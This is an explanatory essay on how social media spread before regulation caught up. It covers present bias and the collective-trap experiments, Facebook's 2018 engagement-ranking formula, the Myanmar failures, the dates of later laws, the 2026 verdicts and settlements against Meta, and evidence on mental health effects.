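That difference is rarely zero. In the example with five laboratories, suppose one has wrongly concluded that the product is good. There is a 50% chance that at least one of the other four will make the same mistake, so a laboratory that says somebody else would have released it is right only half the time. In the other half, holding back prevents the harm altogether. Even when somebody else is certain to release the product six months later, waiting gives schools, courts and security engineers that time to prepare.

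The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a similar belief about what others were doing. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His fear was reasonable in wartime, but people who believe they are in a race can rarely check how close their rivals are.

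The excuse that rivals will release a product anyway can also make itself true, because a company that acts on it may give those rivals a reason to release theirs. Hinton told Lazarus that once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, Google had "no choice" about putting out its own systems. If he is right, OpenAI's decision helped cause Google's.

If somebody else would have caused the same harm, somebody else would probably have produced the same benefits, so a builder who is easy to replace deserves less credit as well as less blame. But whoever does the work still gets the shares, the prize and the pleasure of discovery. The excuse that somebody else would have built it anyway lets builders count less harm against themselves without giving up any personal gain, which may help explain why it is so popular.

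### What users enjoy now and regret later

Users have their own reasons to take up a product before anyone knows its effects. One is present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards more weight than one would choose to on reflection. Suppose an hour of videos tonight would give someone 10 units of pleasure, but the resulting tiredness would cause 14 units of discomfort tomorrow. The person gives full weight to the present and 70% weight to anything later. Tonight, the pleasure counts as 10 and the discomfort as 9.8, so they watch. If they had decided yesterday, both would have been in the future, so the pleasure would have counted as 7 and the discomfort as 9.8, and they would have chosen to go to bed.

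Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured how much people's phone use depends on self-control problems, which they defined as the tendency to use apps more today than one would have chosen in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the participants installed an app that recorded how long they used their Android phones. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

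The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which weakens when people use the apps less.

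A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. They used the apps 22 minutes a day less (16%) than people without the limits. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People have little reason to pay for limits on themselves unless they expect to use the apps more than they plan to.

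A lasting reduction would save more than 22 minutes, because using the apps less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a mathematical model and estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to costs. The experiment measured the 22-minute reduction directly, but the researchers had guided people through setting their limits and think that simply offering the tool would have reduced use less.

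Individuals vary widely around the average. *Digital addiction*, a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, before short videos were so widespread. It included only adults who chose to take part, so it doesn't measure how strongly children are affected.

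People can also overuse something they are better off having. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users from $50 billion to more than $300 billion in value a year. Researchers often obtain such estimates by asking how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps it, and the results depend heavily on that condition.

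### Why people use apps they wish didn't exist

A social network can be a collective trap, a product that people use because others do, though many of them would prefer that it didn't exist. A person may join because they enjoy it, or because everyone they know has joined and staying out is lonely. The second case resembles the prisoner's dilemma between two firms, except that the players are customers.

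*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested for one among American college students in the summer of 2023. It asked them how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. The table shows users' average answers.

| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Student wants $55 | Student wants $47 |
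| The student, when researchers also ask the others to leave | Student wants $39 | Student wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Student would pay $24 | Student would pay $6 |

The same students can want $55 to quit TikTok while others keep using it and be willing to pay $24 for everyone to quit. Compared with a campus without TikTok, a student with exactly these values is $24 worse off when everyone uses it and $79 worse off as the only one not using it. Quitting alone would make the student $55 worse off, so they stay, even though they would prefer that everyone quit. Leonardo Bursztyn described such a user's position to Marketplace in *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can’t* (2023): "it's painful, but it's less painful than being the one who's not using it."

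The students' explanations fit this account. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that among users who would prefer the platform not to exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. TikTok users mentioned entertainment and addiction more often than Instagram users. Present bias, which could keep someone scrolling even if nobody else used the app, differs from a collective trap, which even a person with perfect self-control could fall into. The two may reinforce each other, since one person's excessive use gives their friends more to miss.

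These answers are more reliable than those in an ordinary survey because money was at stake. The researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer, and that anyone selected would receive it only if they had been willing to accept less. Students who asked for more than their real price couldn't raise the payment, but could lose a deal they wanted. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, the students placed a positive value on the product's existence, so the wording alone can't explain the negative values for TikTok and Instagram.

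The study still has important weaknesses. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The students also had to imagine everyone at their university leaving the platform, which had never happened. In the Instagram study, they thought there was about a 45% chance that the researchers would carry out this mass departure. Those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the platform's existence, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the result.

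The students' choices about money also don't match what they said when asked directly. About 60% of TikTok users gave the app's existence a negative value, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% gave it a negative value and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The choices about money involved removing an app from one campus for four weeks, and people who would welcome that may not want it gone everywhere for good. The evidence that many students felt trapped is fairly strong, but the exact share is uncertain.

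Closing one app wouldn't necessarily free them either. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared how much people valued other social apps if only they left TikTok and if a US ban made everyone leave. People valued the alternatives substantially more under a ban, which makes sense because their friends would be looking for another app too. A campus that left TikTok together might therefore end up in the same trap on another app.

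### Quick success and slow harm

A company can see within days whether people use a new feature. It usually runs an A/B test, giving the feature to a random group of users and comparing them with users who don't have it. If the first group spends longer on the app, the engineers have evidence that they did well and managers have a figure to show investors, and neither has to wish users any harm to benefit.

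The test may miss harm that comes later. If a feature makes people sleep less and their marks fall at the end of the school year, a two-week test will record only the extra use. Allcott and colleagues note that time spent can't distinguish a feature that people enjoy from one that weakens their self-control, since both keep them on the app. In the example of present bias, the company records an hour of watching but doesn't know that the same person would have chosen sleep the day before.

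Even a long test can miss shared harm. Suppose a feature makes students feel left out whenever their friends are online, and the company gives it to half of a campus. The students without the feature have friends who use it, so they may feel worse too. If both groups become equally unhappy, comparing them will show no difference, and the company may conclude that the feature is harmless. People without accounts won't appear in the data.

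A collective trap can make harm look like success. If staying off a platform becomes lonelier, more people join, and existing users demand more money to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can therefore increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. They give the examples of TikTok hiding comments from people without accounts and X blocking them from reading full threads. Some of the researchers have since founded a company that helps people take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

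A builder can't tell from usage figures which kind of success it has had. In the 2023 study, 94% of the students assigned to the Instagram questions were active users of Instagram, and 99.8% of those assigned to the map questions used map apps. Yet 58% of participants asked about Instagram said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 5% of those asked about maps.

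## How did social media spread ahead of the rules for it?

When Facebook prepared to sell shares to the public in February 2012, it presented its usage figures as proof of success. Its prospectus, *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), reported 845 million monthly users, up 39% from a year earlier, and 483 million users on an average day, up 48%. The main American law on such a site's legal obligations dated from 1996, eight years before Facebook existed.

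### Why growth came first

Facebook charged its users nothing and sold advertisers access to them. In 2011 it made a profit of $1 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, eWeek reported from the prospectus, or about $4.40 in revenue for each person using the site monthly at year's end. Someone who stayed twice as long saw more advertisements and cost little more to serve. Schneier on Security's *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* describes this business model as something of an accident, because the early web had no easy way to charge people very small sums and users were accustomed to free access. Once platforms depended on advertising, they put engagement ahead of everything else.

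Social networks also have a strong network effect, meaning they become more useful to each person as others join. By the end of 2011, Facebook's users had made more than 100 billion friend connections. A rival with better privacy settings would have started with none, and people couldn't easily take their photos and contacts with them. Early growth was therefore worth more to Facebook than the advertising it brought in at the time, because it made the company harder to displace later. Facebook could have lost that advantage if it had spent a year studying its product's effects.

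Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, defended speed in a letter to investors in the company's prospectus. He wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. TechRadar's *10 things Zuckerberg's letter teaches us about Facebook* quotes the company's motto, "Move fast and break things," and his explanation that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough."

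Facebook's early motto, "Move fast and break things", was advice to programmers, who can often undo a bad change within minutes. In 2014 Facebook replaced it with "Move fast with stable infrastructure". The new motto addressed failures that cost Facebook money, such as site crashes, but not harm to other people.

Competing companies then copied each other's new features before anyone had studied them. Snapchat introduced Stories, collections of photos and videos that vanish after a day, in 2013. Facebook tried and failed to buy the company that year. Instagram, which Facebook owned, launched its own Stories in August 2016, and by the following April they had more daily users than Snapchat. After TikTok became popular with an endless feed of short videos, Instagram launched Reels in 2020 and YouTube launched Shorts. In each case, a company copied what had held people's attention on a rival's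 app and offered it to a larger audience. Declining to copy a feature would have done little to protect a company's users, since they could still find it in other apps.

### What Facebook scored in 2018

Engagement ranking orders what users see by how likely they are to click, comment, share or keep watching. Facebook had ranked its News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open Facebook, this way for years before it changed the formula in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The company already counted reactions, comments and shares. It would now also predict which posts would start conversations between friends and relatives, and rank those higher.

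Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site, and presented this as an acceptable trade-off for their well-being. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes internal documents that suggest another motive. In late 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, and the company drew up the new measure quickly that December. The two accounts are compatible. Facebook could accept less passive viewing if people went back to posting and replying, because its business depended on users interacting with each other.

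The formula became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to American regulators, Congress and journalists in 2021. In outline, the system gathered the posts a user could see and estimated the chance that the user would like, comment on or share each one. It multiplied each chance by the points for that action, added up the results and put the posts with the highest totals at the top. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that a like was originally worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Interactions between friends counted for more than those between strangers.

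The table applies those points to two posts with invented probabilities.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Chance of a substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening video | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| Insult to some group of people | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1.55 |

The user is more likely to respond to the gardening video than to the insult, so the video would appear first if every type of response counted the same. Under the 2018 points, the insult scores more than three times as high as the video, mostly because it draws comments. The formula counts a comment of thanks the same as a comment in a quarrel. The real system was far more complicated. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* puts the number of variables at more than 10,000, and engineers changed them constantly.

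### What the researchers found and which fixes they got

Publishers noticed the change within months. Jonah Peretti, the head of the website BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 that the most divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Hagey and Horwitz also describe a 2019 internal report on European political parties. One party in Poland told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

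These reports matter more than a count of angry posts would, because they show publishers and parties changing what they produced. Even a user who never commented would have read a more hostile feed and been governed by politicians who campaigned to suit it. But publishers and parties also had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change hadn't caused them.

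The extra points for emoji reactions caused a longer argument inside Facebook. Staff had warned early that the points could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. By November 2019 an internal study had found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more common on political and health misinformation than on other political and health posts. Managers considered a proposal to cut the points that year but dropped it at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of a reaction to one and a half likes, and it later cut the weight of "angry" to zero.

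The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that after the last step, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook could have had these benefits years earlier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the newspaper that people will exploit any system that optimises for something, and that Facebook kept a team to find and limit the damage.

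The newspaper's emphasis on anger drew fair criticism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that all the reactions had the same extra weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argued that the documents showed unintended consequences, but that the newspaper's readers would conclude Facebook had promoted anger for profit. Both objections weaken the claim that Facebook set out to enrage people, but neither refutes the 2019 finding, because a reaction that is rare overall can still boost the posts that attract it.

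The emoji fix also did not change the larger part of the formula. With reactions worth 1.5 points, the insult in the table still beats the gardening video by 1.34 to 0.38, because most of its score comes from comments. Changes to the core of the measure met more resistance. In 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to pass through long chains of resharing, where misinformation was common. Facebook removed it for political and health topics. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to all topics if it meant a material loss of MSI.

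These documents were written when the decisions were made, unlike the later confessions of former insiders. They show that fixes were easier to get approved when they involved no trade-off or covered only a few topics, and that managers weighed a broader fix against its effect on the measure that had caused the trouble. They don't show how much harm the broader fix would have prevented.

Later lawsuits pointed to a similar calculation about teenagers. A plaintiffs' brief made public in November 2025 alleges that researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, recommended in 2019 that teenagers' Instagram accounts be private by default. According to the brief, the company's growth team estimated that the change would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021 and extended the protection to all teenagers in 2024. Meta says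 the plaintiffs chose misleading quotations. The brief is weaker evidence than the full documents would be, because lawyers selected the passages, but it is hard to see why the company would estimate lost users unless managers wanted to know the number before deciding.

At a federal trial in August 2026, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar described a culture obsessed with user numbers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). He said internal studies found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly admitted. Lawyers for the states also accused Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, of promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break, even though very few of them used it. Meta denied the states' allegations.

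### Myanmar

Facebook began spreading in Myanmar before the 2018 formula, and it reached people there faster than the company learned their language. Under military rule, a SIM card had cost hundreds of dollars. After the government let in foreign phone companies, the price fell to about $1.50 in 2014. Millions of people bought their first phone, often with Facebook already on it. By 2018 about 18 million people, roughly a third of the population, used the site, and many of them used little else online.

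Facebook gained these users without opening an office in Myanmar. A Reuters investigation in August 2018 found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese. Software didn't make up for the shortage of reviewers. Reuters found a post calling for the killing of Muslims that Facebook's translation tool had translated as a remark about rainbows. Many phones in Myanmar also used a non-standard way of encoding Burmese letters, which made it harder for software to detect harmful posts.

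Facebook had warnings that its site could contribute to violence in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false rape accusation spread on Facebook before riots in Mandalay that killed two people, and the authorities temporarily blocked the site. In May 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role there that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

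In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A year later, a fact-finding mission appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council reported that generals should be investigated for genocide. It called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate and said the company's response had been slow and ineffective. The mission didn't claim to have measured Facebook's effect on the violence, and it asked for an independent study. It also regretted that Facebook couldn't supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

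On the day the mission published its main findings, Facebook removed the army chief and other military figures from the site and said it had been too slow to act. In November 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment, it admitted it hadn't done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence offline. By then it had about 100 reviewers who spoke Burmese.

The army planned the campaign and its soldiers carried it out, and it had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived, so nobody can say how many people would have been safe without the site. Facebook's failure to prepare is easier to judge. Once it was under pressure, it hired most of those reviewers within about a year. It could have afforded them earlier. If each had cost $50,000 a year, 100 of them would have cost $5 million, or half of one percent of Facebook's 2011 profit. But users in Myanmar brought in little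 advertising, and the people in most danger had no way to penalize the company for neglecting them.

The same weakness turned up elsewhere. The Haugen documents listed by Gizmodo include one on a ranking experiment meant to reduce inflammatory posts and misinformation in high-risk countries such as Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. In Facebook's internal post about an experiment in "At-Risk" countries, staff acknowledged that the software for recognising political content covered many of them poorly. They planned to judge the results partly by MSI and the number of visits. A colleague asked whether the link between resharing and misinformation held in those countries, because the data came only from the United States.

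### How late was the law?

Facebook launched in February 2004 and took four and a half years to reach 100 million users. The table therefore counts from August 2008, a reasonable date for mass use.

| Date | Rule | Years after August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Section 230, United States | 12.5 before |
| April 2000 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act takes effect, United States | 8.3 before |
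| January 2018 | Network Enforcement Act applies in full, Germany | 9.4 |
| August 2023 | Digital Services Act applies to the largest platforms, EU | 15.0 |
| March 2025 | First main duties under the Online Safety Act, United Kingdom | 16.6 |
| December 2025 | Minimum age of 16, Australia | 17.3 |
| August 2026 | Court order limiting teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, most of the United States | 18.0 |

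The two earliest entries show that some law already applied to social media as it grew. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what their users post. Congress passed it when the typical case was a message board, and it later protected companies that chose which posts billions of people would see. The children's privacy law restricted collecting data from under-13s without a parent's consent. Facebook and Instagram banned children under that age, but many joined by giving a false date of birth. At the Los Angeles trial in 2026, Zuckerberg acknowledged internal documents showing that Meta knew such children were on its app and said he wished the company had found them faster, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*.

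How long the gap lasted depends on the harm in question. Germany's law came a little over nine years after social media reached mass use. It required large networks to delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million, but didn't regulate how they ranked posts. The EU's Digital Services Act was the first of these laws to make the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks created by their own design, undergo audits and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Those requirements came 15 years after mass use, five and a half years after Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking change, and about six years after TikTok launched outside China in 2017.

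A law's start date also makes lawmakers look faster than they were. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms came under it. Britain's government published its plans for the Online Safety Act in 2019, but Parliament did not pass it until 2023. Platforms had to act on illegal content from March 2025 and protect children from other harmful material from July.

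Australia went further and required ten major platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026, about five weeks after the ban began, the country's online safety regulator said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so this is nearly two accounts for each of them. The figure shows that companies could identify many young users once they faced fines, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts, moved to other apps or spent less time online.

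### American juries

The United States passed no comparable national law, and change came through the courts. Tristan Harris, an industry critic who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, told Frueh (2023), in *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, that the problem was design and the business model, and that moderating content wouldn't fix it. Plaintiffs' lawyers also focused on design, because Section 230 protects companies from claims about users' posts. They sued over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content.

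The first personal case to reach a jury concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian who said she became addicted to social media as a child. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that in March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent, knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. It assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. Including punitive damages, Meta owed $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, owed $1.8 million. Meta responded that no single app explains a teenager's mental health, and Google that YouTube is a streaming platform rather than a social media site. Both companies have appealed. The verdict applied to one person and did not settle whether social media harms young people on average.

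New Mexico won much larger sums from Meta in two cases of its own. In the first, over children's safety, a jury set a penalty of $375 million in March, and a judge later added $567 million for teenagers' mental health. The second arose from the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their consent. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports that jurors in September found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading and counted more than 43 million violations. The law allowed up to $5,000 per violation, or about $219 billion in total, and in October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. Meta calls the case a tax on speech and says it will appeal.

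Meta settled with most of the other states in August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Under the agreement with more than 50 attorneys general of states and territories, users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They will also be able to choose a feed without personal recommendations. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the changes and ten years to pay up to $17.2 billion. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion.

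The agreement tries to address the rivalry between platforms. Meta (2026) says that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." If YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits, the daily allowance on Meta's apps falls to one hour and the night block starts at 10 p.m. Meta also owes its last $5.3 billion only if both companies adopt the limits and make matching payments. It therefore pays less if it has to compete under stricter rules than its rivals, which NPR interprets as a cushion against that disadvantage. This gives Meta a reason to accept limits first, but YouTube and TikTok have little reason to follow apart from the lawsuits they face.

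| Case against Meta | Outcome in 2026 | Sum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | Jury verdict, March | $4.2 million from Meta, $1.8 million from Google | Both appealed |
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict, March, and later court order | $942 million | Meta says it will appeal |
| Most states and territories | Settlement, August | Up to $17.2 billion over ten years | In force |
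| New Mexico, privacy | Jury verdict, September, and court order, October | $25 billion | Meta says it will appeal |

Meta can afford even these amounts. Schuettler (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, puts its revenue for the previous year at more than $200 billion. The settlement with the states costs at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of that. The New Mexico order is about an eighth of a year's revenue, and Meta's shares were up 2% after the announcement. Damages can make a company test a product before release only if, at that point, it expects to have to pay them. In 2012 or 2018, Facebook's managers had the protection of Section 230 and had seen no adverse verdicts of this kind.

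The remaining lawsuits could change that expectation for the next product. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending cases against four companies, around 2,000 of them from school districts. If the companies paid between $2 million (the low end of other reported settlements) and $6 million (the amount Kaley won) in each of the other 7,800 cases, the total would be $16 billion to $47 billion. Many of these cases will probably fail or settle for less. The school districts' claims could add a great deal, since one district in rural Kentucky was due to receive $27 million from the companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026).

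The companies have mostly avoided further verdicts in the personal cases. Two teenagers were due to go to trial against Meta and Snap, Snapchat's owner, in Los Angeles in late October. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), Meta settled with one just before the trial and with the other after jury selection had begun, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Brewer's *Texas Appeals Court Delays TikTok Safety Trial* (2026) reports that in November a Texas appeals court paused a trial over TikTok's safety claims.

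Clough (2026) reports in *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told* that plaintiffs in the federal litigation asked a judge in November to punish Meta for wrongly withholding tens of thousands of documents as legally privileged. The plaintiffs allege that Meta handed over the documents only after a court-ordered review.

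## How much harm did social media do, and how certain is it?

The jury in Kaley's case had to decide what two companies' products did to one person. Most researchers instead estimate an average effect across thousands of users, which can be close to zero even if a few suffer badly. If a platform with 100 million users made one in 100 severely depressed and left the rest unchanged, the average would hardly change, but a million people would be severely depressed.

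Some severe harms are visible without an experiment. *Mountains of Evidence*, from social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, calls cyberbullying and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) direct harms, as opposed to depression that builds up over time. If a stranger blackmails a teenager through an app, the teenager has plainly been harmed. But counting the victims doesn't show how many would have been blackmailed somewhere else.

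Social media can also harm society in ways that no study of individuals would detect. The hatred that spread on Facebook in Myanmar endangered people whether or not they had accounts, and a change in how parties campaign affects everyone those parties then govern.

### How big is a tenth of a standard deviation?

Researchers report average effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people are spread around the average. The standard deviation of adult men's height is roughly 7 centimetres, so a tenth of a standard deviation is about 7 millimetres.

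If well-being follows a bell curve, a person at the 50th percentile who improves by 0.05 standard deviations moves to the 52nd, and one who improves by 0.1 moves to the 54th. If you picked one person at random from a group that had improved by 0.1 and one from a group that hadn't, the first would feel better about 53 times in 100.

A small decline in mental health can matter across a population, even if hardly anyone would notice it in a friend. Suppose 10% of young people are depressed enough to need treatment, and everyone's depression then worsens by 0.1 standard deviations. The share needing treatment would rise to about 12%. In a country with 10 million young people, that is nearly 190,000 more young people needing treatment.

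| Study | People or survey responses | What changed | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's arrival at US colleges | 359,827 | A whole college gained access | Mental health 0.085 worse |
| Facebook deactivation, 2018 | 1,637 | Individuals left for four weeks | Depressed feelings 0.09 lower |
| Facebook deactivation, 2020 | 17,802 | Individuals left for five extra weeks | Emotional state 0.060 better |
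| Instagram deactivation, 2020 | 13,480 | Individuals left for five extra weeks | Emotional state 0.041 better |

### Facebook comes to college

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages, partly because it had too few servers to admit them all at once. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used these stages as a natural experiment, a situation in which events divide people into groups that researchers can compare. They matched the dates on which 775 colleges gained access with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey.

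The study's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at colleges that have just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. If distress rises by five points in the first group and three in the second, the method attributes two points to Facebook. The subtraction removes the effects of lasting differences between colleges and of national events that affect all students alike.

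Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and that the share of students with depression rose from 25% to 27%. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus, were poorer or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. This suggests that people felt worse when they compared their social lives with what they saw on the site.

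The method works only if mental health at the two groups of colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook. It might not have, because selective colleges got Facebook first and their students already had worse mental health. But Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, and allowing each group its own trend reduced the estimate only to 0.077.

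A greater difficulty is that Braghieri and colleagues studied an early version of Facebook that hardly anyone uses now. In 2004, it had no News Feed. They calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, but only if its use and effects stayed constant and the effects didn't accumulate. Their finding that the effects grew with longer exposure casts doubt on the last condition. Their estimate of Facebook's effect in the mid-2000s is good evidence, but the 24% figure is closer to an informed guess.

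### Paying people to leave

An experiment can deal with unknown differences between people by assigning them to groups at random. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly chose some people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They reported greater well-being and were less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Many went on using Facebook less after the experiment ended.

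The next experiment was far larger. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only, so that both groups experienced leaving. Afterwards they asked everyone how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

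Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle to the 52.4th percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was roughly equivalent to four people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result is less certain. It was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.016), but not after the researchers corrected for testing dozens of outcomes, most of them political.

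Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and dividing a sample in enough ways will produce some group with a large effect by chance.

Phone records from some of the participants show that about three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving Facebook went to other apps, as did all the time they saved by leaving Instagram. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other phone apps. It could show that Instagram is slightly worse for people than its substitutes, but not how they would feel if they used all of these apps less.

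Fewer than 1% of the people who saw an invitation completed the study, and all of them were adults. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, although the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta couldn't block publication. Within these limits, the Facebook estimate is precise. Five more weeks away from Facebook changed the average participant's mood only slightly, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations. But if Facebook had made 1% of users worse by two standard deviations and left the others unaffected, the average effect would have been only 0.02, which even this experiment would probably have missed.

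### Changing the feed

The same partnership between Meta and outside academics tested whether the design of the feed affected people's politics. Andrew Guess and colleagues published two of these experiments in 2023. One showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of ranking posts by engagement, and the other removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. In a third, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None of the changes detectably reduced polarisation around the 2020 election.

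These results count against the idea that an algorithm can quickly change an adult's political opinions. BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti and the Polish party described a different harm to Facebook, that ranking had changed what publishers and politicians produced, and the results are weaker evidence about that. A person who sees the newest posts first still sees posts from people competing for attention in everyone else's ranked feed. To test Peretti's complaint, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole country and wait for its publishers to respond.

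### When everyone leaves at once

A similar problem affects experiments on mood. Suppose using an app lowers a student's well-being by four points, and having friends who are always on it lowers it by another six. A student who is the only one without the app loses three points from missed invitations. Quitting alone therefore gains a student four points and loses three, so an experiment would measure a gain of one, even though each student would gain ten if everyone quit.

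The experiment could also overstate the harm. A student who quits alone may still hear about parties and local news from friends who stayed, and the experiment doesn't measure the loss of that information if everyone left. The students in the collective trap experiment put a price on everyone leaving, but nobody observed how they would have felt afterwards.

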